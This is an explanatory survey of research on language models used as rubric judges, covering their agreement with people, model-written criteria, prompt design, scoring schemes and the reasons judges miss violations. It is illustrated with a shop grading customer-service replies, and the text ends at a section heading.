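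Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On news summaries, the targeted edits raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits left it almost unchanged at 0.572. But agreement with human experts, measured by Kendall's tau, barely changed (−0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and on chat about set topics, neither kind of agreement showed an effect that met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

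The shop's rule about products shows how this could happen. Some judges might count a discount code as a new product and others might not. An editing model given this disagreement could add "discount codes do not count", and the judges would then agree. But if the owner doesn't want upset customers to be offered discount codes, the edit would make all the judges wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Three of their five judges were Claude models, as was the editor, so a more varied panel might behave differently.

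Their preliminary checks also showed that judges can misapply negative criteria. One medical criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Given a response made up entirely of such questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but then returned "true", meaning that it met the criterion. GPT-6 Luna passed the same response without explanation. This was one invented example, but the shop's "does not invite her to spend money" has the same structure. A safer version would ask the judge "Does the reply invite her to spend money?" and have a program record a yes as a violation.

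### Why exam answers are easier

A cheap judge may grade as well as an expensive one if the rubric is clear enough. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each graded at three levels of reasoning effort, using answers written by the same models. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Judges more expensive than these gave almost the same scores.

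Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers.

| What the judge received | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

So nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer. Without it, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and judges that reasoned longer stayed closer to the original scores. The test included only the six cheaper settings, so it does not show how much better an expensive judge would have done without the rubric. Scores changed least on questions the judge could solve, such as one in mathematics.

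The shop can write an answer key for its refund procedure because it decides what the procedure is, but it has no official apology to compare replies against. Two replies can both sound sorry with almost no wording in common, and a reply that copies most of a good apology can ruin it with one sarcastic word. Labelled examples are the nearest substitute for an answer key, but they show only a few of the acceptable replies.

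Lin's essay questions come closer to the problem of tone. The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the judges had a rubric with 26 score levels or no guidance. Because no person graded the essays, Lin could not say whether they were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart. High agreement among judges on exam questions is therefore poor evidence that they would grade an apology correctly.

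### Criteria written by a model

Writing criteria by hand is slow, and a model can produce a list in seconds. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses when it uses model-written criteria instead of expert-written ones. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference, and experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each instruction. The same judge chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric.

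| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the benchmark over-represents pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. That selection makes the test unusually hard, and the gap of 22 to 28 points between the two kinds of rubric could be smaller on ordinary responses.

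The models' rubrics often missed what the situation called for. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Writing more rubrics didn't help, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 samples and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two human criteria per instruction, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

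Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, although some may be reasonable requirements that the experts left out. The judge still made some errors when it had good criteria. In one case, it noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better.

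In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that giving a model a few sample rubrics made the criteria it drafted only modestly more like human ones. Retrieving rubrics for similar questions helped more. However, criteria that resemble human ones do not necessarily lead to better verdicts.

These results seem to conflict with EvalGen, where eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions matched the criteria they wanted. But people recognise a good criterion on a list more easily than they notice a missing one. The shop's owner could write her own list before comparing it with the model's, so that she doesn't overlook the rule about upset customers because the model left it out.

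## How a judge reaches a verdict on a criterion

A judge applies each criterion the shop has written, such as the rule about spending: "If the customer's message shows that she is upset, the reply does not invite her to spend money." The shop decides beforehand what the judge reads, whether it reasons before answering, and which answers it can give. The verdict depends partly on these decisions and partly on the judge.

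### What goes into the prompt

For this criterion, the prompt must include the customer's message, the draft reply, the criterion, and instructions on how to grade and format the judge's answer. For a factual criterion, such as the one about the refund, it must also include the correct answer.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a layout like this to compare judges on 5,003 human-labelled items. Each request opened with about 1,600 tokens (word pieces) of fixed instructions, followed by one criterion, the input and the text to grade. The judge could also decline to decide, but the three language models did so only 12 to 29 times each. The order of the parts affects the cost, because some providers charge less for an opening that many requests share. Here the criterion came before the text, so requests with different criteria shared only the fixed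 instructions, and the researchers paid almost full price each time GPT-5.6 Luna reread the same text for a new criterion. Putting the criterion last would probably have been cheaper.

The wording of the grading instructions matters too. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that instruct the judge to return "true" only if the response meets every part of a criterion. The prompts also describe each criterion as "objective and binary", which is fair for IFEval's word counts but would be odd for a subjective criterion such as "sounds sorry". *Rubricon* (2026) compares two grading prompts on more than 3,400 expert-graded items. One prompt generally produced closer agreement with the experts across four judges.

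Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested a strict prompt that required explicit and complete compliance. On records of coding agents at work, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six judges in this comparison. Each judge also graded only a fifth of the test set, so some of these changes may be noise. Still, anyone who switches judges should test their prompt again.

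A judge that sees two drafts of the same reply may grade one against the other instead of against the criterion. To guard against this, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) puts outputs for the same source in separate batches.

### Yes/no, three levels or five

With a yes/no scale, the judge must either pass or fail a half-compliant reply, and judges often pass it. A three-level scale adds "partly", but its designers must then define where "partly" begins and how many points it is worth. A scale from 1 to 5 has four boundaries to define. Peng and colleagues chose yes/no because people can label it reproducibly, whereas graded scores need much more subjective calibration.

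Language models can grade much lower than people on a five-point scale. Rao and Callison-Burch's data included 258 essays by learners of English, each graded on six traits. People gave 36.3% of the grades at level 4 or 5, but none of the three models gave those levels more than 4.2% of the time. The models matched the human grade exactly in 14% to 30% of cases, compared with 51% for one human rater against the others. On average, the models graded 0.8 to 1.3 levels below the human grades. Rounding accounts for about a quarter of a level, because nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels and the researchers rounded these up. The models had only short descriptions of the levels and no sample essays, so they may have lacked conventions that guided the human raters.

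If the shop accepted only replies with a tone grade of 4 or more, a judge like these would reject nearly every reply. It could still rank two drafting models correctly if it graded both too low by the same amount.

### From verdicts to a score

Let vₖ be 1 if the judge marks criterion k satisfied and 0 if it marks it violated. With n criteria, the two common scores are:

Mean share = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

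All-or-nothing = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Suppose a drafting model meets each of 20 criteria in 95% of its replies, so a reply meets 95% of the criteria on average. The share of replies that meet all 20 depends on how the failures are distributed. If the failures are independent, that share is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would be 95% if the same 5% of replies failed every criterion, and 0% if every reply failed exactly one.

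In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same responses. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 79% of the constraints on CFBench and met every constraint for 46% of the instructions. CFBench has about 4.3 constraints per instruction, so if failures were independent, the model would have met every constraint for roughly 37% of the instructions.

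The judge's mistakes compound in the same way. Suppose the judge from the first calibration table, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.60, grades 20 criteria and its errors are independent. It gives a flawless reply a perfect score 36% of the time and a reply with one violation a perfect score 15% of the time (0.40 × 0.95¹⁹). A shop that sent only replies with perfect scores would discard nearly two-thirds of its flawless drafts. To keep 90% of them, it would need a judge with about 99.5% sensitivity.

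The mean share avoids this waste, but it barely separates the two replies, which would score 95% and 92% on average. It suits training because a reply that fixes one of three faults gets a higher score. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to what a customer experiences, although it fails a reply for a missing order number just as it does for an insult. The shop could compromise by requiring a few essential criteria and averaging the rest.

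### How RubricEval was made

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges decide whether a response meets a single criterion. It collected 4,273 instructions with 20,685 criteria, all written or checked by people, from six instruction-following benchmarks, including InFoBench and ComplexBench. One of nine open models answered each instruction, so the violations are ones that models actually make.

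Models also did most of the labelling, in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 each graded a response's whole checklist in one call. If all four agreed on a criterion, the researchers dropped it.
2. The same four models graded each remaining criterion in a separate call and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set with their verdict as its label.
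3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and each gave a verdict. If these two agreed, the item went into the hard set, and if not, the researchers discarded it.

This produced 3,486 items, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard. The four models had initially disagreed even on the easy items. The table shows balanced accuracy. Only four of the listed judges graded both sets.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Part in the labelling |
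| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | – | 84.8% | Gave final verdicts |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9% | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6% | Gave final verdicts |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% | One of the four graders |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 59.2% | One of the four (experimental version) |
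| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% | One of the four graders |

GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, scored 55.97% on the hard set, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. o3 scored highest, with 84.81%.

### How far to trust the hard-set scores

Two people checked a sample of 160 items from both sets and agreed with 85% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.70. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 79% to 90%, and it is probably lower for the hard items alone. In an earlier trial, the four graders matched human labels 96.6% of the time when they agreed with each other, and the procedure for disputed cases matched them 85.4% of the time. So a judge that matched people on every hard item might well score no more than 85% against these labels, and the differences among the leading judges mean little.

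o3 also had an advantage, because it had helped to produce the labels. The advantage may not have been large, since Gemini 3 Pro came within two points of it without taking part and scored slightly higher on macro-F1 (79.5% against 79.1%).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 scored poorly partly because the hard set consists of cases on which they and the other two graders had disagreed. When four models disagree on a yes/no question, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such questions cannot exceed 75%.

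For the same reason, the 56% figure does not measure GPT-4o's accuracy in everyday grading, where many criteria are uncontroversial. The benchmark also leaves out any criterion on which all four models made the same mistake at the first stage, and users would find those errors the hardest to notice.

### Tone, persona and topic

Pan and colleagues also sorted the criteria into 13 types. The table shows plain accuracy for the types closest to the shop's soft constraints.

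| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | 79.4% | 87.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Conditional logic | 78.0% | 84.8% | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| Topic scope | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Task completion | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| All 13 types | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Three of the four judges did better on tone than on the whole set. A typical tone criterion is that a travel script stays friendly and engaging throughout. Persona criteria were harder for most of the judges. One is that a response fits "a painfully shy 11 year old girl", and readers might reasonably disagree about how much such a girl would say. Three of the four judges also did worse than average on topic scope, which is close to the shop's rule about answering only what the customer asked.

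However, these figures measure agreement with labels from other models, so the good result for tone doesn't show that judges assess tone as people do.

### One call per criterion or one per checklist

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the judge graded one criterion per call or the whole checklist at once, and whether it wrote out its reasons before giving its verdicts. The figures are balanced accuracy on a sample from both sets.

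| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion per call, reasons first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Giving reasons before the verdict added 7 to 9 points, and grading each criterion in a separate call added 7 to 12. But the way the benchmark was built favours separate calls. It contains only criteria on which the four models disagreed when they graded whole checklists, and the labels for the easy items came from separate calls with reasons, some of them made by GPT-4.1. On those easy items, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% with separate calls and 79.8% with whole checklists, a gap of 16 points. On the hard items, where the separate calls had also disagreed, the gap was only 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen.

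Studies with human labels give more mixed results. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and other models that don't reason by default did better with separate calls, whereas o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which do reason, did slightly better with the whole list. This fits the earlier finding that separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on InFoBench. Rao and Callison-Burch made 27 comparisons with newer judges, all of which reason, and found a clear difference in only four, two favouring each method.

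In Peng and colleagues' tests, putting several criteria in one call reduced accuracy mainly when the material was long. It made little difference on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, but on coding records averaging 49,400 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

Separate calls also raise the cost by less than they raise the number of requests. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests, but their bills rose by only 23% to 82%, because most of the cost came from what the judge wrote for each criterion. For a 120-word reply and a judge that reasons, a single call is probably good enough, though a calibration set could confirm this cheaply.

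Reasoning isn't always worth the extra cost. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev was clearly less accurate than the reasoning judges in 4 of 27 comparisons and clearly more accurate in another 4. It cost between 1/29 and 1/325 as much.

### A gap of 25 points on the same responses

The choice of judge can change a model's score more than a good deal of training would. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same CFBench responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the judges graded whole checklists without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the constraints satisfied and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they graded each constraint in a separate call and gave reasons, scores still ranged from 62% to 74%. The experiment had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was most accurate. GPT-4o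 was also the judge for the 79% that Wen and colleagues report for this model on CFBench, and a stricter judge might have given a much lower score.

The newest judges in RubricEval date from late 2025, and later models seem to differ less in how many criteria they mark as satisfied. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 454 criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and each marked between 38.5% and 41.2% of them satisfied. Despite these similar totals, any two of the judges agreed on only 84% to 91% of the individual criteria.

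Peng and colleagues compared newer judges with human labels on RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 criteria. The table shows balanced accuracy. The "people" row gives the average for the initial human labels, scored against the final labels that the researchers produced by settling disagreements.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
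| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges perform almost as well as people here, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does slightly better than people on research reports. But Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of their original criteria because they depended on subjective preference or couldn't be settled from the evidence. A criterion like the shop's rule about grovelling might have been removed. The HealthBench criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's study describe how a chatbot should behave, and doctors had labelled them. Accuracy was lower on these criteria, where three inexpensive judges from 2026 agreed with the human majority on 70% to 80% of verdicts.

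### IF-Critic, a judge trained for the task

General-purpose models are expensive judges when a training run needs millions of verdicts, so Wen and colleagues trained a smaller judge, IF-Critic, from the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A companion model first turns the instruction into a checklist of constraints. IF-Critic then assesses the whole list in one call, writing a short explanation and a verdict for each constraint. The researchers inspected 1,000 checklists from the companion model's test outputs and found that 97.5% were entirely correct.

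The training examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote five critiques of each response. Because its verdicts contained errors, Wen and colleagues filtered them in four steps:

1. Two other models checked each explanation and whether the verdict followed from it. The researchers removed any critique that failed, 11.3% of the data.
2. For length constraints, a model extracted the relevant passage, code counted its length, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique using the count.
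3. The majority verdict became the label, unless fewer than 75% of the remaining critiques supported it. In that case, the researchers dropped the constraint.
4. Among the explanations for the majority verdict, they kept the one most similar to the others.

Of 353 verdicts checked by hand, 96% were correct. IF-Critic first learned to imitate these critiques. The researchers then had it write ten critiques for each response and looked for wrong verdicts. When a critique was faulty, they made a copy in which they replaced only the wrong parts, and trained the model to prefer the copy. This concentrated the training on the verdicts that had been wrong.

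The table shows the F1 score for "violated" on four test sets, and the average F1 for both verdicts. People labelled the first three sets, and code checked Multi-IF. The general models' results come from whichever of the two calling methods gave them the better average.

| Judge | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Average, both verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IF-Critic | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
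| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.898 | 0.857 |
| o4-mini | 0.753 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.579 | 0.828 | 0.815 |

IF-Critic's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is narrow and comes from two of the four sets. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its training examples, is wider, and much of it is probably due to the filtering. Removing all the filtering lowered IF-Critic's average from 0.865 to 0.790, and removing only the length check lowered it to 0.816. Wen and colleagues report that IF-Critic picked the better of two responses far more often than four specialised judges did, but they excluded the pairs to which IF-Critic gave equal scores.

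The stronger argument for IF-Critic is its speed as a source of training rewards. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using the average share of constraints that IF-Critic judged to be met as the reward, then repeated the training with QwQ-32B as the judge. Each training step took about a third as long with IF-Critic. On SysBench, which tests whether models follow system prompts, the share of constraints met rose from 60% to 81% with IF-Critic and to 76% with QwQ-32B. GPT-4o, the most generous judge in Pan and colleagues' comparison, graded that test. Multi-IF results are checked by code, so they do not depend on a model's leniency. The first-turn score on Multi-IF rose from 76.1% to 81.9% with IF-Critic and to 78.6% with QwQ-32B.

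## How often judges miss violations

High agreement can hide missed violations, as the shop's first calibration table showed. The labels in MCJudgeBench, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, are similarly lopsided. People marked 555 of its 653 constraints satisfied, 65 violated and 33 partly satisfied.

### A judge that marks everything satisfied

A judge that always returned "satisfied" would have an accuracy of 0.85 on these labels. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.31, because its F1 score would be 0.92 for "satisfied" and 0 for the other two labels.

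The table compares this imaginary judge with the real ones. The last column gives the share of constraints on which a judge changed its verdict at least once in five runs with random sampling.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "satisfied" | – | 0.850 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.60 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.52 | 7.4% |
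| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 0.57 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.53 | 24.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.60 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 0.61 | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.64 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.59 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.62 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 0.770 | 0.44 | 35.4% |

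All eleven set-ups beat the imaginary judge on macro-F1, but only three beat it on accuracy, the best by less than a point.

Real judges lose accuracy because they also mark down constraints that people consider satisfied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the highest macro-F1, yet it labelled only about 541 constraints correctly, 14 fewer than the imaginary judge. The satisfied constraints it marked down must therefore outnumber the violated and partial ones it labelled correctly by 14. A team choosing by accuracy would prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning, which is much worse at identifying violated and partial constraints.

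### Partly satisfied constraints

The judges did best on "satisfied", less well on "violated" and by far the worst on "partial". When people had labelled a constraint "partial", most judges marked it "satisfied" more often than "partial".

This matters even for a shop that uses a yes/no scale, because a half-met criterion should usually count as violated. Suppose a judge caught all 65 outright violations in MCJudgeBench but passed all 33 partial cases. If partial cases count as violations, its specificity would be 65/98, or 66%. One example of a partial case is a reply that apologizes for the damage but hints that the customer should have opened the parcel sooner. The judge may pass it because it contains an apology.

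The benchmark is too small to measure these rates precisely. If a judge recognised half of the 33 partial cases, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 67%, even if the cases were independent. People also find borderline cases hard to judge. Three annotators agreed closely on a shared tenth of the instructions, with pairwise kappas between 0.81 and 0.93, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these cases remain subjective. Only 51 of the constraints concern style, so the results are weak evidence about tone.

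### Stable verdicts can be wrong

A judge that always returns "satisfied" is perfectly consistent but misses every violation, so consistency alone doesn't show that a judge catches violations. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable real judge over five runs, but several less stable judges had higher macro-F1. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it made three of them less stable.

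They then switched off random sampling and rearranged the prompt without changing its content, for instance by listing the constraints in a different order. The rearranging changed 2.9% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Small edits to the response that left every human label the same changed 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts. Llama 3.2 3B also often returned output the program couldn't read. Counting those failures as changes raises its figure for rearranged prompts from 10.5% to 27.6%.

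Edits that changed whether a verdict was correct fixed errors about as often as they introduced them. Most judges' verdicts also varied more across repeated runs on instructions with two constraints than on those with longer lists of constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that longer lists may divide the instruction more clearly.

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only with errors that vary from run to run. If a judge is correct on a criterion 40% of the time, and its runs are independent, a majority of three is correct 35% of the time. Peng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b nine times on criteria for coding agents. On a fifth of the criteria it was wrong more often than right, and a single run on those criteria was correct 10.5% of the time. Majority voting over the nine runs lowered its overall score by 3.6 points, but raised the scores of five other judges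 by 0.6 to 4.0 points.

### Earlier tests with known errors

Researchers had noticed missed violations well before MCJudgeBench. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, only one response follows the instruction, and the judge has to pick it.

In 319 of the pairs, the researchers tried to make the disobedient response attractive. One method was to find a similar instruction that asked for something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger source answered the similar one. For the shop, a pair might contain a clumsy explanation of how to get a refund and an elegant explanation of how to exchange a gift. The researchers then discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly and checked the rest by hand.

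With a plain prompt, GPT-4 judged 93.5% of 100 ordinary pairs of responses correctly, but only 73.1% of the adversarial pairs. With improved prompts, its best result on the adversarial pairs was 82.8%. Two experts agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, or 95%. The way these pairs were selected made them especially hard for ChatGPT, so its near-chance results overstate how badly it judged in ordinary use. But the task was easier than grading against a criterion, because the judge knew that one of the responses had to be worse.

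In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B and had experts mark whether each contained an error. The tasks were writing math problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question had an answer. About 72% of the responses contained an error, so a judge that passed everything would have been right about 28% of the time.

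Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models as error detectors. GPT-4 and Claude 3, the strongest at the time, had "very low recall", meaning they missed most errors. This is recall of errors, so it corresponds to specificity. All 12 models did much worse than people. Voting among several runs or several models did not help, and open models often gave faulty reasons even when their verdict was right.

Another approach is to plant errors in good answers. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, producing 2,400 damaged answers through 22 kinds of changes that affected facts, reasoning, coherence or compliance with the instruction. On average, five judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Researchers who plant errors know exactly what is wrong with each answer, but the planted errors may differ from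 those a model makes by itself.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers from the same model, one correct and one subtly incorrect, to questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. GPT-4o chose the correct answer about 57% of the time, similar to its score on RubricEval's hard set. The reasoning model o1-preview reached about 75% with the same prompt. Given such a large improvement within a few months, the 2023 and 2024 figures are poor estimates of how much a current judge misses.

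These tests provide little evidence about how well judges grade tone, because Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote pairs without an objectively better response, and Kamoi and colleagues designed their tasks to exclude subjective questions.

### Judging agents in 2026

Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges on RuVerBench. On the research reports, 17 of them had a balanced accuracy between 85.6% and 94.7%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6%. Scores on the coding records ranged from 61.7% to 89.4%.

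People marked only 145 of the 843 coding criteria as violated. Balanced accuracy accounts for that imbalance but does not show how many violations a judge missed. With a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, GPT-5.4 could have missed anywhere from none to 21% of them.

Peng and colleagues read through leading judges' errors and found two main patterns. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as full compliance, as the judges in MCJudgeBench often did. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its statistical test and its measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a report that was supposed to use only information from 2019 to 2023, because the report stated that time frame, although some of its evidence was older. GPT-5.4 noticed that a coding agent had combined some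 repetitive tests as required, but missed others that the agent had not combined.

In the other pattern, the judge adds requirements to the criterion. One criterion asked for a research answer to describe filters that block code matching public sources. The answer did so, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not calling the filters a necessary safeguard.

A judge can also replace the criterion with a more familiar rule. One coding agent had to write to the user in Chinese but wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user had written in English. In another case, the agent had hidden instructions to keep certain passwords secret and not to mention that rule. The agent refused to reveal a password but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided quoting its hidden instructions, and the judge answered yes because the agent had refused to reveal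 secrets.

How strict a judge is depends on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records, often enforcing conditions that were optional or did not apply, but lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient with coding records but strict about facts and formatting in research reports. The shop therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict with other material will be strict with the shop's replies.

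### Why a judge passes a violation

Sometimes the judge can't do the task it is grading. If the reply gives the wrong last date for returning the parcel, a judge that makes the same mistake counting the days will pass it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*, where financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions and their answers. Experts then graded 1,200 model responses to these questions and to questions from an older benchmark. When judges had no correct answer to compare against, they agreed closely with the experts only on questions they could answer correctly themselves.

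A judge may also lack a fact it cannot work out, such as the shop's refund policy. It should then decline to judge, but a study using questions on fire-safety law suggests that it may guess. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each require two linked Korean regulations. For example, one regulation counts a floor as "windowless" if its qualifying openings total no more than a thirtieth of the floor area, and another defines how to measure that area. Given both texts, GPT-4o answered 85% of questions correctly. Given only the first, it should have chosen "cannot be answered", and it did so 72% of the time. Four other models did so between 43% and 54% of the time, even though the prompt told them to choose that option when the answer was missing.

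Training two of these models further on legal texts made them better at answering when given both regulations but worse at detecting when one was missing. These models were answering questions, not grading answers, but a judge trained on thousands of ordinary refund policies could easily grade as if the shop followed one of them. The judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study were also allowed to decline and almost never did.

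Fluent writing is a third cause, and the LLMBar results are the clearest evidence. Telling GPT-4 to put compliance with the instruction ahead of other qualities, along with a few similar rules, raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Also asking it to reason before choosing lowered accuracy to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the written reasoning was often even more biased towards the more polished response. Current judges reason better, as the gains in MCJudgeBench show, but they can still give persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts. Two models trained to score responses, one on human preferences and the other on simulated ones, did far worse than guessing on the same LLMBar pairs, at 38% and 31%.

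Omissions are also hard to catch, because a judge has to check the whole reply to establish that it never mentions the refund deadline, whereas it needs only one sentence to identify an insult. Under the RuVerBench instructions, human labellers count a criterion as satisfied only if there is positive evidence for it. The absence of an obvious violation isn't enough, and neither is a plan to do something, since it doesn't show that the agent did it.

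That rule needs care with negative criteria such as "does not invite her to spend money", which a reply satisfies by leaving something out, and with missing items that have requirements of their own. One instruction in MCJudgeBench asks for an age rating followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response is only "R-rated". People marked the explanation as missing and its length and tone criteria as violated. A judge that reads the criteria literally could pass the last two, because an explanation that doesn't exist is neither too long nor too emotional. The length and tone criteria can prevent this by requiring that an explanation be present.

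### What reference answers repair

A reference answer is a correct response, or the correct facts, placed in the judge's prompt. It helps most when the judge can't solve the task or lacks the policy. Krumdick and colleagues found that answers written by experts largely removed the drop in agreement on questions the judges couldn't answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed with people more closely when given better references than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model. Doddapaneni and colleagues also found that judges noticed more of the planted flaws when they had a reference. Similarly, on Lin's exam questions, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect.

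A judge can write its own reference, but this is much less useful. In LLMBar, GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose only from 80.8% to 82.6% when it first answered the instruction itself and then compared the two responses with its answer. The gain is small probably because a judge that misunderstands the instruction will repeat the mistake in its reference.

### A judge that rejects too much

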